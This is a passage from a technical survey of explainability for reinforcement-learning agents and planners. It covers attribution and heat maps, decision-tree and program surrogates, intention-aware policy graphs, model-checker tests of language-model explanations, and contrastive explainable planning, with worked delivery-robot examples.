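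In 2020, a team made stronger use of attribution on an agent it had trained with PPO for about 2 billion steps on CoinRun, a platform game with a coin at the end of each level. The team traced the agent's output to a hidden layer, the third of five that scan the image for patterns, rather than directly to pixels. It combined the layer's 32 channels into a few *features*. The researchers then looked at the images that activated each feature most, which let them label the features "buzzsaw obstacle", "coin", "enemy moving left" and so on.

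They then calculated how much each feature contributed to the critic's value, using a method called *integrated gradients*. If A(x) is the layer's activity for image x, and F is the rest of the network, which turns that activity into a value, the attribution is

$$A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A(x))\, d\alpha$$

In effect, the calculation turns the layer's activity up from zero to its actual level and adds up what each part contributes to the value. The contributions sum to F(A(x)) − F(0), the whole difference between the value and a fixed baseline. Because the only reward is for the coin, the value is roughly the probability of finishing the level.

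The agent failed about 1 level in 200, and the researchers could usually work out why. In one case, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The network has no memory, so the agent drifted too far right and hit the saw. In another episode, the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin.

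The researchers then tested their labels by editing the network. They changed the next layer's weights so that it no longer received the buzzsaw feature. If the label was right, the edited agent should hit more buzzsaws and otherwise play as before. They did the same for enemies moving left, and ran each version on 10,000 levels:

| Version | Failed at a buzzsaw | Failed at an enemy moving left | Failed at an enemy moving right | Other failures |
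|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The buzzsaw edit had the effect expected from the feature's label and almost no other. The enemy edit was less precise, since the agent also hit more enemies that were moving right, perhaps because enemies can turn round. As the last row shows, the agent with the buzzsaw edit still avoided far more buzzsaws than an agent that could not see them, so the network must have other ways of detecting them, much as the maze network had other ways of tracking the cheese.

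These features were readable only in one layer and only after training on many different levels. The team therefore proposed the *diversity hypothesis*, that a network usually develops readable features only for the aspects of a game that vary enough during training. CoinRun rearranges its objects in every level, and the readable features were the ones for objects. The game has simple rules and few visual patterns, and the layers that handled small patterns or combinations of objects were much harder to read.

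To test the hypothesis, the team trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two researchers judged what share of each agent's eight main features made sense. The average was 20% with 100 training levels, 14% with 1,000 and 84% with 100,000. Over the same range, success on new levels rose from about 63% to 99%. However, the judgements were subjective, the judges could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. The team called the hypothesis "highly unproven". If it is right, Breakout and Amidar are poor places to look for features that make sense, because those games vary little from one play to the next.

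### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The best recent case for heat maps comes from Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They compared groups of 10 agents trained by different methods, adding up each object's brightness on the heat maps over 50 images instead of interpreting single frames. In Breakout, the bricks received about 60% of the total brightness for agents trained with two Q-learning methods, but only about 20% for agents trained with PPO or A2C. If those figures reflect what the agents rely on, changing the bricks' colour should hurt the Q-learning agents more. The change cut the Q-learning agents' scores almost to zero, while the PPO and A2C agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on any of the agents. Three other ways of making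 the maps also showed that the Q-learning agents relied heavily on the bricks.

This is good evidence that the Q-learning agents depended on how the bricks looked, but it does not show what they used the bricks for, such as finding tunnels. The method also requires researchers to choose the objects in advance. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss relations such as distance and speed, so it may not answer the question about Amidar's enemies, which was about distance.

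Attribution methods can also pass the same test and still disagree. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) compares three of them on networks that choose delivery routes. Changing the input that a method ranked highest altered the network's decision about half the time, and the three methods' average rates were within 0.02 of each other. But the methods disagreed about which kinds of information mattered most, so passing this test does not show which explanation is correct.

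Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, tested written explanations of three policies for Crafter, an open-world survival game. A language model wrote the explanations using several tools, including one that scores how much each feature contributes to a decision. A second language model then used each explanation to predict what the policy would do in edited situations, and a program ran the policy to check. Explanations were scored by the share of these predictions that were correct. The best existing approach, a dashboard of the tools' outputs, scored 0.20. The score rose to 0.46 when the system tested its own claims by editing the situation and running the policy before it wrote the final explanation. When it reflected on its draft without running any tests, it scored 0.18.

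Atrey and colleagues' conclusion has therefore held up, although there are now better examples of how to act on it. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) still describe the central problem as the lack of a known mechanism to check explanations against. They built an exact, differentiable copy of the Atari console so that researchers can test attribution methods on a system they fully understand. A method that passes could still fail on a trained network, because the test covers the console and not the agent playing on it.

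### Why a heat map does not show an expected future

A heat map backed by an experiment can support a claim about present inputs, such as "this agent's choice depends on the colour of the bricks in front of it". Explaining the choice in terms of the future requires more than this, even when the attribution method is mathematically sound.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) presents one of the most careful methods. It uses *Shapley values*, which give each feature its average effect over every order in which the features could become known. Suppose the robot's network gives B a probability of 0.50 given no information, 0.80 given only that door A is locked, 0.55 given only that the robot has no key, and 0.93 given both facts. The door adds 0.30 if it becomes known first and 0.38 if it becomes known second, so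 its share is the average, 0.34. The key's share is 0.09, and the two shares add up to the full rise of 0.43.

Beechey and colleagues can divide the expected return among the features in the same way, and they argue that earlier Shapley methods did this incorrectly. But the result still shows how much each current feature contributes to the expected return, not which future events make up that return.

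In the chain of two decisions, an agent that goes up twice and one that goes down twice can have perfect critics that assign the same value to every state. If the critics also assign the same values to every blurred or masked input, their heat maps will be identical, even though the agents are heading for different places. The actors' heat maps may differ, but they show only which inputs affect the next move.

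Greydanus and colleagues' heat map of a Space Invaders critic shows that its value estimate depended on an alien's pixels at that moment. They went further when they wrote that the critic highlights the alien "in anticipation of an upcoming reward". The network could have learned this dependence simply because rewards had often followed similar images, without representing the shot or the hit. To find out whether it represents them, researchers have to look for future events in its internal activity, for example with linear probes, and then change that activity to see whether the agent's behaviour changes too.

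## Can a trained policy be turned into a readable program, tree or graph?

A heat map does not make the network itself readable, but researchers can build a simpler, readable policy that imitates the network. This copy, called a *surrogate*, may be a decision tree, a short program, a list of rules or a graph of observed behaviour.

A surrogate for the delivery robot could be a single rule: if door A is locked, take B; otherwise take A. If A was locked in every recording, this rule could match them all and still misdescribe a network that takes B whether or not A is locked. Evaluating a surrogate therefore means checking how often it chooses the same action as the network and whether its choices depend on the same inputs.

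### Imitating a network with a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as "is the ball to the left of the paddle?", that ends in an action. One way to make one is to record a trained network's choices and fit a tree to them. But the tree will sometimes make a mistake, which can lead to situations the network never got into, and the recordings contain no examples of what to do there. A method called DAgger addresses this by running the tree and looking up what the network would have done in each situation the tree reached.

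Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, added a way to concentrate on costly mistakes. Their algorithm, VIPER, works as follows:

1. Run the trained network and record the states it visits.
2. Label each state with the action the network chooses there.
3. Give each state a weight, which is the cost of the worst mistake possible there, and draw a training set in which heavily weighted states appear more often.
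4. Fit a decision tree to this training set with a standard algorithm.
5. Run the tree, label the states it visits with the network's choices, add them to the recordings and go back to step 3.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that did best in testing.

The weight is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where V and Q are the network's value functions. If the robot's only options in the loading bay are B, worth −7, and fetching the key, worth −9, the weight is 2. At the top of a staircase, where a wrong turn would cost 100, the weight would be 100.

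Networks trained by methods like PPO produce no Q-values, so Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability instead. In the loading bay, the weight is then log 0.93 − log 0.07, or about 2.6. This measures how much more likely the network is to choose B than the other action, which may not match how much reward a mistake would lose, because a PPO network can put almost all its probability on one action even when the choice hardly affects the reward.

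On the video game Pong, VIPER produced a 769-node tree that, like the network, achieved the maximum score of 21. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. VIPER's trees are still not the best possible for their size, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

The result is easier to read for some tasks than for others. A three-node tree can keep a pole upright on a moving cart, but a tree that imitated a PPO network controlling a simulated half-cheetah had 9,757 nodes. That tree scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. A person could follow one path through it but couldn't understand the whole tree.

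VIPER also has to query the network in every round, so it can't be used when only old recordings are available. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, instead fit a simple linear policy to stored recordings. They use each action's advantage to focus on the decisions that matter most, such as the few moments in financial trading when a price moves sharply.

### How often the copy agrees

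The usual measure of agreement is *fidelity*, the share of held-out states in which the surrogate and the network choose the same action. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, measure it for a PPO network that reconfigures a power grid. A tree with 100 leaves chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, and agreement rose to 99.9% when a match among the top three actions counted. The tree shows that most of the behaviour consists of a few checks of how the substations are connected, followed by one of two switching actions. But in more than a fifth of the test states, an explanation taken from the tree would be for an action that the network did not prefer.

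Making the surrogate larger does not always help. Dmitruka and Freivalds also fitted a forest of 100 trees with 190,628 nodes in total, and it agreed with the network in only 63.3% of states. Size can also be a drawback in a single tree. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes a tree for each agent in a team, with about 1,800 internal nodes at a depth of 15 and 4,200 at a depth of 20.

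Even very high fidelity can be misleading, because it counts every state equally. Bastani and colleagues prove this with a corridor example, in which the best policy walks left and turns off just before the end to collect a large reward. If the corridor extends 99 steps in each direction, a surrogate that always goes left matches 99 of the best policy's 100 moves but misses the turn and earns nothing. A surrogate that always goes right matches only 1 of the 100 moves, but it reaches another reward at the right end and earns more than 299 of a possible 300.

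It is possible to put a limit on the damage. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) turns a policy into rules in the logic language Prolog and considers a network that always takes its most probable action. Let ε be the share of the network's states in which the rules choose differently, and R_max the largest reward or penalty for a single step. The expected returns then differ by at most

$$\frac{2 R_{\max}\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

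In a problem with a finite number of states, a program can calculate ε exactly, but the limit is loose. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the expected discounted returns of any two policies can't differ by more than 200 anyway, and a disagreement rate of 1% gives a limit of exactly 200. The rate has to fall to 0.01% to bring the limit down to 2.

Comparing scores avoids the problem with the corridor, but it doesn't show whether a tree copies its network accurately. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) reports that a tree imitating a PPO network scored 488 at balancing a pole, against the network's 500. In Lunar Lander, where the task is to land a spacecraft, the tree scored 233 and the PPO network it imitated scored 149, so the tree can't be an accurate copy. On the half-cheetah, the tree scored 5,023 and the network, which was trained by another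 model-free method, scored 8,898.

### How easy the copy is to read

Studies with human participants are expensive, so Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, used two proxies for simulatability, which is how easily a person could work through a policy by hand. The first is the time a computer takes to calculate one action, which stands for the effort of working out a single decision. The second is the program's size in bytes, which stands for the effort of reading the whole policy. A deep tree can do well on time but badly on size, because each decision follows only one path through the tree.

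To make the comparison fair, every policy is "unfolded" into plain Python code that does one operation after another. Without this step, policies of the same type got almost the same measurements regardless of how many parameters they had.

Kohler and colleagues fitted about 40,000 surrogates to existing networks on 16 tasks, including simple control problems, simulated robots and Atari games. The surrogates were linear formulas, two kinds of decision tree and very small neural networks. Trees were easier to simulate than networks when measured by time, but a network could score better than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by size.

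Kohler and colleagues found no general rule that more readable policies perform worse, although people often assume one. In Lunar Lander, simpler policies scored as well as more complex ones up to a point, and in Pong only fairly simple surrogates for the original networks solved the game. The best compromise between simplicity and score was a small network in Lunar Lander and a tree in Pong. But the surrogates reliably matched the original networks only on the simple control problems, and on average they fell short on the robot tasks and Atari games. None solved Seaquest, a submarine game whose state takes 180 numbers to describe.

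The results therefore suggest that on some tasks a small policy is good enough and there is no reason to use a larger one. They do not show that people understand the small policies, because running time and file size measure work for a computer.

One of the unfolded programs illustrates the difference. In the Mountain Car task, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The program calculates three scores from the car's position x and velocity v, and takes the action with the highest:

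| Action | Score |
|---|---|
| Push left | 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575 |
| Do not push | −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63 |
| Push right | −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054 |

At x = −0.5 and v = −0.05, the scores are 1.63, −1.66 and 0.02, so the program pushes the car left. Anyone can work this out with a calculator. Trying other values shows that the program mostly pushes the car the way it is already rolling, or lets it coast. The purpose of building up speed to climb the hill is not written in the program, so a reader has to infer it from knowledge of the task.

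### Same choices, different reasons

The Pong tree cannot be choosing its actions in the same way as the network it imitates, because the network processes images of the screen, while the tree uses seven numbers that describe the ball and the paddle.

A surrogate can also have faults that the network lacks. Bastani and colleagues made a simplified Pong in which the player faces a wall, and used VIPER to extract a 31-node tree that earned the maximum score in testing. Using a verification program, they then found that the paddle could oscillate and miss the ball if the ball started near the edge of the screen. The original network did not fail in that case, so anyone using the tree to explain the network would have wrongly attributed the fault to it.

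The researchers repaired the tree by adding one test at the top, then proved that it never loses. This suggests that surrogates are better used to replace the network. If the tree controls the paddle, its tests are the actual reasons for the paddle's movements, and how the network made its decisions no longer matters. However, the tree may perform worse than the network.

When the network still chooses the actions, more recordings of the same kind will not show what its choices are based on. In the CoinRun training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "go right" and "go to the coin" lead to nearly the same moves, and a tree built on either rule would have high fidelity to the network. Moving the coin would show which tree still matches the network.

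### Policy graphs and computed intentions

A *policy graph* is a surrogate that someone can build by watching an agent, without access to its network. The builder first chooses *predicates*, which are descriptions that can be true or false of a situation, such as "door A is locked" or "the robot has the key". A program then records the agent's behaviour, translates each moment into predicates, and counts how often each action follows each situation and where it leads. Situations are the graph's nodes, and actions are its edges. If the robot took B on 93 of the 100 occasions when it was in the loading bay with door A locked, the edge for B gets a probability of 0.93.

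A program can use these counts to answer simple questions about the robot's behavior. Asked "What will you do when door A is locked?", it answers "take B, 93% of the time". Asked "When do you fetch the key?", it lists the situations in which the robot does so. Asked "Why did you take B?", it can list the differences between this situation and similar ones in which the robot acts differently.

All these answers concern the next action. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, extended the method to purposes. A person first writes down some *desires* that the agent might have. Each desire d consists of a set of situations and an action a_d that would fulfil it there, such as handing over the parcel when the robot is in the office. The agent's *intention* in situation s is the probability that it will go on to fulfil the desire:

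$$I_d(s) = \sum_{p} P(p)\; P(a_d \mid \text{last situation of } p)$$

The sum covers every path p through the graph from s to a situation where the agent could fulfil the desire, except paths on which it has already done so. Suppose the robot takes B with probability 0.93 and then always reaches the office. Otherwise it fetches the key and then reaches the office half the time. Once there, it hands over the parcel with probability 0.9. Its intention to deliver is 0.93 × 0.9 + 0.07 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.87.

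The user also sets a threshold, such as 0.5, and the method attributes an intention to the agent only when the probability reaches it. To answer "What do you intend to do?", the program lists every desire that meets the threshold. For "Why did you do that?", it lists the intentions that the action made more likely to succeed. For "How will you do it?", it moves from each situation to the possible next one with the highest intention. In the cooking game Overcooked, one such answer was to pick up the soup, go right, go down and deliver it.

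The program assembled that answer from the graph. Although the answer looks like an explicit plan, the method doesn't show that the network had stored those steps. The answer is also optimistic, because the program picks the most favourable outcome at each step rather than the most likely one.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested their graphs on Overcooked agents with two measures. "Interpretability" is the share of time in which the agent has at least one attributed intention, and "reliability" is the probability that it fulfils an intention once attributed. With a threshold of 0.5, one PPO agent scored 77% on interpretability and 91% on reliability. In a more cramped kitchen, agents that specialised in delivering soup had an attributed intention only about 15% of the time, because they appeared idle for most of the rest. The first agent's partner could not reach the pots or the serving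 area, so none of the listed desires matched anything it could do.

The researchers also tested an agent that acted at random, and its reliability was high too. In a few rare situations, random moves were likely to end in one of the desired actions, so the method attributed an intention to an agent that had none. A high intention value helps with prediction because it shows that an outcome is likely, but it doesn't show that the agent is aiming at that outcome. In the CoinRun training levels, a successful agent would have had high intention values both for getting the coin and for reaching the end of the level.

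The graphs can still help people find problems. A plot of one agent's intentions over time showed a period when it was holding soup but failed to deliver it. The agent had got stuck trying to pick up an onion as well. The researchers suspect that it had learned to keep the counter clear of onions, but they did not test this.

### How the predicates shape the answer

A policy graph can explain an agent's actions only in terms of the predicates chosen for it. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary agent at a traffic light. The agent always goes up on green, always goes left on yellow, and goes in any direction except up on red. Green is rare. If the only predicate is "the light is green", the graph correctly shows that the agent always goes up on green. If the only predicate is "the light is red", the graph merges yellow and green into one situation, in which the agent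 goes up about one time in ten. This second graph makes the agent's most important decision look like an occasional random choice, yet it scores better on a common measure of how predictable the agent's actions are.

Missing data can force researchers to use poor predicates. In *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) built a graph from 830 short driving scenes using 11 predicates. One predicate records whether a traffic light is nearby, but the map data did not include the light's colour. For the desire to stop at a light, the researchers therefore assumed that every light was red, so a car that rightly drives through a green light counts as failing to fulfil that desire.

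One way to check the predicates is to run the graph as a policy and compare its score with the original agent's. *Policy graphs in action* treats a close match as validation of the graph's explanations. For one agent in Overcooked, graphs that left out the partner's position scored zero, while the original pair averaged about 108 points. Adding the partner's position brought the graph's score to within a point of the original, which is good evidence that the position matters for playing well. But the intention measures for that agent hardly changed from one set of predicates to another, so they did not reveal that some of the graphs could not play the game at all.

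Graphs built from observation also have trouble with actions the agent rarely or never took. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues note that to answer "why did you not do that instead?", a program would need a causal model of what the other action would have led to.

### Testing explanations written by language models

Language models can explain a policy in ordinary sentences, so nobody has to choose predicates or read a tree, but they can produce plausible but false statements. Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, test these explainers against a *model checker*, a program that calculates exact probabilities from a complete formal description of an environment.

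The questions come in ten types. Five concern a single state: how likely success is from there, whether every successful route passes through it (a *bottleneck*), which action is best, which is worst, and how all the actions rank. Two concern a group of states, with one asking whether it contains a bottleneck and the other whether it contains a dead end. The other three compare two states and ask which is more promising, which is safer and which is the bottleneck. The program favours difficult cases, such as two states with almost equal chances of success.

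Gross and Spieker tested three open-weight language models on seven small environments, including a slippery grid, a stock-trading task and a reservoir:

| Source of the answers | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 85% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70% | 30% |
| Random guessing | 51% | 49% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 43% | 57% |

Questions about dead ends and worst actions were the hardest, with average scores of about 60%. Explanations of safety decisions would often rely on such facts. Results also varied greatly between environments. Qwen3.5 scored 99% on the well-known puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, but the solution may have been in its training data. It scored 59% on a job-scheduling task, where guessing scored 53%. The strongest current models would probably make fewer errors than these three.

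The questions cover the environment and the best possible behaviour in it, not what a particular network does. Gross and Spieker describe passing as a necessary condition for faithful explanations, since a model that cannot tell which action is dangerous cannot reliably explain why a policy avoided it. Passing is not sufficient, however. "B is the best route because door A is locked" would pass because it is true of the robot's building, even if the network takes B every day regardless of the door. The model checker can also analyse one fixed policy, which would catch false claims about where that policy's actions lead. Testing whether the locked door influenced the network's choice would still require opening it.

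## What questions can an explicit plan answer?

A policy graph is little help in answering "why didn't you do something else?" A planning model is more useful because it covers actions the agent has never taken. For example, a program can use the delivery robot's model to work out what fetching the key would lead to, even if the robot has never fetched it.

Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, list six questions that people might ask about a plan. Answering such questions is the aim of *explainable planning*, the field for which their paper proposed a roadmap. Each answer draws on different information:

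| Question | Where the answer comes from | Example from the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | The action's effects, and the later steps or goals that need them | Fetching the key makes it possible to unlock A |
| Why didn't you do something else? | A second plan that includes the alternative | Using A would mean fetching the key first |
| Why is your plan better than mine? | The costs, and the measure for comparing plans | B takes 7 moves, and A with the key takes 9 |
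| Why can't you do that? | A precondition that fails, or a proof that no plan exists | Door A is locked |
| Why do you need to replan now? | New observations, compared with what the remaining steps require | The robot came back without the key, and unlocking A requires it |
| Why don't you need to replan? | The same comparison | Someone has unlocked door A, but the route through B does not depend on it |

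### Reasons, obstacles and changes of plan

A useful answer to "why did you do that?" traces the action's effects to a later step that needs them. Fox and colleagues point out that answering "because it got me closer to the goal" gives people no new information. In one plan for an electricity network, the planner reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon, which made it possible to meet peak demand in the evening, when the network would be too heavily loaded to reconfigure. A reader could easily miss the connection because the two events were far apart in the plan.

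"Why can't you do that?" has a short answer when a precondition fails, as it does for the locked door. The question is harder to answer when the action is possible now but makes the goal unreachable later. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, give an example from a warehouse where two robots, Tom and Jerry, move pallets between shelves. A robot must set up a shelf before a pallet can go on it, and it can't do this while carrying a pallet. Jerry is already carrying one when Tom sets up a shelf, and someone asks why Tom doesn't pick up the pallet next to it instead. If Tom did, both robots would be carrying pallets with no shelf ready, and neither could ever put its pallet down.

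That explanation fits in a sentence because the warehouse is small. In a larger problem, a program may have to rule out a vast number of possibilities to show that no plan exists. Fox and colleagues say it is extremely challenging to turn such a search into a short, clear argument.

Questions about replanning arise while a plan is running. ROSPlan, a system for running plans on robots, collects the fixed facts that a plan's steps rely on and raises an alert if one proves false. Fox and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle inspecting a structure that observed, at time 215, that two waypoints were not connected. The plan required it to travel between them at time 401. The alert identified both the fact that had changed and the step that would fail.

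A check like this can show that a plan will still work, but it doesn't test whether the plan is still the best one. Suppose a caretaker unlocks door A just before the robot leaves the loading bay. "Take B" does not depend on door A, so the check raises no alert, even though going through A would now take 4 moves instead of 7.

### Turning a question into a second plan

"Why B rather than A?" is a *contrastive question*, because it compares what the planner chose with an alternative that the person has in mind. Cashmore, Collins and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service*, built a program that answers such questions by making the planner solve a slightly different problem:

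1. The person chooses a form of question and fills in the actions it is about.
2. The program turns the question into a constraint and adds it to a copy of the planning model.
3. The original planner solves the changed problem.
4. The program checks the new plan against the original model.
5. It lists the actions that the two plans share, the actions removed and added, and the difference in cost.
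6. The person either stops there or asks another question, about either plan.

Most planners accept only a starting state, a goal and a set of actions, so the constraint has to be expressed in those terms. Krarup and colleagues worked out how to do this for several types of question. For "why B rather than A?", the program adds two facts to the problem. "A used" starts false and becomes true when the robot takes A, while "B not used" starts true and becomes false if the robot takes B. The goal requires both facts to be true, so a plan can succeed only if it uses A and avoids B.

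For the delivery robot, the planner returns "fetch key, unlock A, take A", which costs 5 + 0 + 4 = 9. To check this plan, the program applies its actions in the original model. The robot starts in the bay without the key, so it can fetch it. It can then unlock the door and go through A to the office. The comparison is:

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Actions kept | None |
| Actions removed | Take B |
| Actions added | Fetch key, unlock A, take A |
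| Difference in cost | 9 − 7 = 2 more moves |

The robot takes B because fetching the key to use A would make the trip 2 moves longer. The policy network's outputs don't include this comparison.

Checking the plan against the original model can catch mistakes in the changed copy. If the program dropped the precondition that door A must be unlocked, the planner would return "take A" as a 4-move plan, and B would look like a poor choice. That plan would fail the check. But the check cannot catch errors in the original model, which Cashmore and colleagues assume is correct. If door A is unlocked but the model still lists it as locked, the program will report that using A takes 9 moves.

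"Why B rather than A?" could also mean "why didn't you go into A straight away?" Then the program keeps the plan up to the moment in question, inserts the person's action and plans again from there. For the robot, this fails immediately because the door is locked. Someone who didn't know about the lock would probably want to hear about it as well as how much worse a plan using A would be, which is what the other version of the question reveals.

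Krarup and colleagues cover seven kinds of question about a plan. A person can ask why an action is missing, why it is included, or why it comes at a certain point instead of another action. The others concern the order of two actions, whether an action happens inside or outside a given period, and whether it could happen earlier or later. In a small study, 151 of the 168 questions people asked about plans were of one of these kinds.

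### When the second plan misses the point

Suppose someone asks why the robot did not fetch the key. The constraint requires only that the plan include fetching the key, so "fetch key, take B" satisfies it. That plan takes 12 moves, and the robot carries the key to the office without ever using it. Fetching the key then looks 5 moves worse than the original plan, although the best plan that includes it is only 2 moves worse.

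Cashmore and colleagues found the same problem in a version of the warehouse. In the original plan, Jerry delivers both pallets, and the work takes 20.003 units of time. The person asks why Tom drives away from a shelf with a pallet on it instead of picking the pallet up. In the new plan, Tom picks up the pallet, immediately puts it back and drives away, and the work takes 23.504 units. The person then asks for a plan in which Tom takes the pallet to its destination. That plan takes 21.505 units, with nine actions kept, four removed and four added. Judging by the first new plan, the person's idea would add about 3.5 units of time, but it actually adds no more than about 1.5.

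Plans that include the requested action to no purpose are difficult to rule out in advance. Krarup and colleagues describe a stricter constraint, which marks every fact that the requested action makes true. If a later action uses a marked fact, the facts it produces are also marked, and the plan counts only if at least one of the goal facts is marked. They tried this with a question about why Tom had not set up a shelf that nobody needed. The planner returned a plan in which Tom sets up the shelf, puts a pallet on it, picks the same pallet up again and then delivers it. This plan met the constraint because setting up the shelf was now formally part of the delivery, although it still served no purpose.

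Even a sensible alternative plan may not reveal the underlying reason for a choice. Fox and colleagues discuss a plan for two planetary rovers in which Rover 0 takes a rock sample and Rover 1 does everything else, finishing at time 53. If the planner may not use Rover 0 for the sample, Rover 1 does all the work and finishes at time 63. Using Rover 0 therefore saves time, but this doesn't explain why Rover 0 does nothing else. When the researchers required Rover 0 to do something, the planner added a single unnecessary drive. When they required Rover 0 to achieve a goal other than sampling the rock, the planner found no plan.

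Comparing the plans showed how much worse each alternative would be, but explaining why required facts from the problem description. Rover 0 could not reach the soil sample, and only Rover 1 carried the right camera for the picture.

### When the planner cannot find the best answer

The quality of a contrastive answer depends on how well the planner solves the changed problem. Krarup and colleagues tested this with 840 randomly generated questions about 12 problems from planning competitions. The median extra planning time was less than 4 seconds on every problem. But in 86 cases, the planner found no plan within the time limit, which was 3 minutes for all but one problem. Those cases are ambiguous because the proposed alternative may have been impossible or the planner may have needed more time.

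Follow-up questions add more constraints. In another test, the researchers asked the planner up to 12 random questions in a row about each of 30 problems, allowing 5 minutes for each question. For 20 of the problems, it was still finding plans after all 12. Its failures were usually caused by one particularly difficult constraint rather than the build-up of many.

The planner may also find an alternative that is better than its original plan. Suppose the robot's planner returned the 9-move route without looking for a shorter one. If a user asks why the plan includes fetching the key, the program forbids that action and finds the 7-move plan "take B", so there was no good reason to fetch the key. In one of the competition problems, which involved moving and stacking crates, the original plan took about 256 units of time, and a randomly generated question led to a plan about 85 units, or a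 third, shorter.

A person can at least see this kind of failure and use the better plan. It is harder to notice when the planner returns a poor version of the alternative, because that makes the original plan look better than it is.

These answers also reveal little about how the planner made its choice. Krarup and colleagues note that their method works the same way with any suitable planner, so it cannot directly answer questions about the planning process.

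### Plans with continuous change

*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) extends the contrastive method to systems in which quantities such as speed and fuel change continuously between actions. An action in such a plan could happen at any moment, so the question "why not later?" raises infinitely many possibilities. A single constraint on the action's time covers them all.

In one of Sarwar's examples, a car starts at rest and has 50 units of time to travel at least 30 units of distance and stop. Each action raises or lowers the acceleration by 1, within limits of −1 and 1. In the original plan, the car accelerates until time 1, cruises at a speed of 1, starts to brake at time 31 and stops at time 32.

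If someone asks why the car stopped accelerating at time 1 and not later, the program adds a precondition that the car may lower its acceleration only after time 1. In the new plan, the car accelerates until time 2, cruises at a speed of 2, starts to brake at time 16 and stops at time 18. When Sarwar asked why the car did not stop accelerating earlier, the new plan took 41.5 time units. The original plan was therefore much worse than the first alternative but better than the second.

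The plan that takes 18 units of time is not the best one either, because a car that accelerates for 5.5 units and then brakes for 5.5 travels 30.25 units of distance and stops at time 11. One contrastive question can show that a plan is not optimal, but it may not lead to the optimal one. Sarwar also describes a way to keep asking for a shorter plan until the planner fails to find one.

That failure can be hard to interpret. For systems with continuous change, no method can determine in every case whether a plan exists. When Sarwar removed the action that lowers the acceleration, the planner found no plan. The reason is obvious, because a car that cannot slow down cannot stop. For less obvious cases, Sarwar uses a verification program to examine a version of the system with slightly looser rules. If that version cannot reach the goal within a certain number of steps, the original cannot either.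 This proves that no plan of that length exists, but does not explain why.

### What a person would have to give up

A contrastive answer describes one alternative plan, but sometimes a person needs to know what is true of every possible plan. A *plan property* is anything that is true or false of a complete plan, such as "takes at most 10 moves". A *plan-property dependency* is a rule about which properties a plan can have together. People can use it to see what they must give up to get something they want.

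Suppose the staff want three things from the delivery robot. They would like the key to end up in the office, door A to stay locked, and the trip to take at most 10 moves. The robot has four possible routes:

| Route | Moves | Key in the office? | Door A still locked? | At most 10 moves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take B | 7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fetch key, take B | 12 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fetch key, unlock A, take A | 9 | Yes | No | Yes |
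| Fetch key, unlock A, take B | 12 | Yes | No | No |

The staff can have any two of three things, but not all three: the key brought to them, door A locked, and a plan of at most 10 moves. If they ask why the robot does not bring the key, a program can show them that bringing it means either leaving door A unlocked or taking more than 10 moves. They can then decide which of the three matters least to them. A single alternative plan would have shown them only one of these two ways to bring the key.

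To find such dependencies, a program can add different combinations of properties to the goal and test whether a plan exists for each. The number of combinations doubles with every extra property, so 10 properties have 1,024 combinations. The program can skip many of them, because adding properties to an impossible combination cannot make it possible. But showing that a combination is impossible requires proving that no plan exists, which is often much harder than finding one. If the planner runs out of time, the program has not established a dependency.

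### Correcting what the person believes

A plan can look wrong because the person judging it has mistaken beliefs about the situation. If a member of staff wrongly thinks door A is open, the robot's choice of door B seems to waste 3 moves. *Model reconciliation* treats the person's beliefs as a second planning model and computes the smallest correction to them that would make the plan look right. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) argue that a good explanation depends on who receives it, just as a doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a patient and to a colleague.

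Let M be the person's model, D the set of differences between it and the planner's model, and π the plan. The program looks for the smallest set of corrections E, taken from D, for which π is a valid plan and

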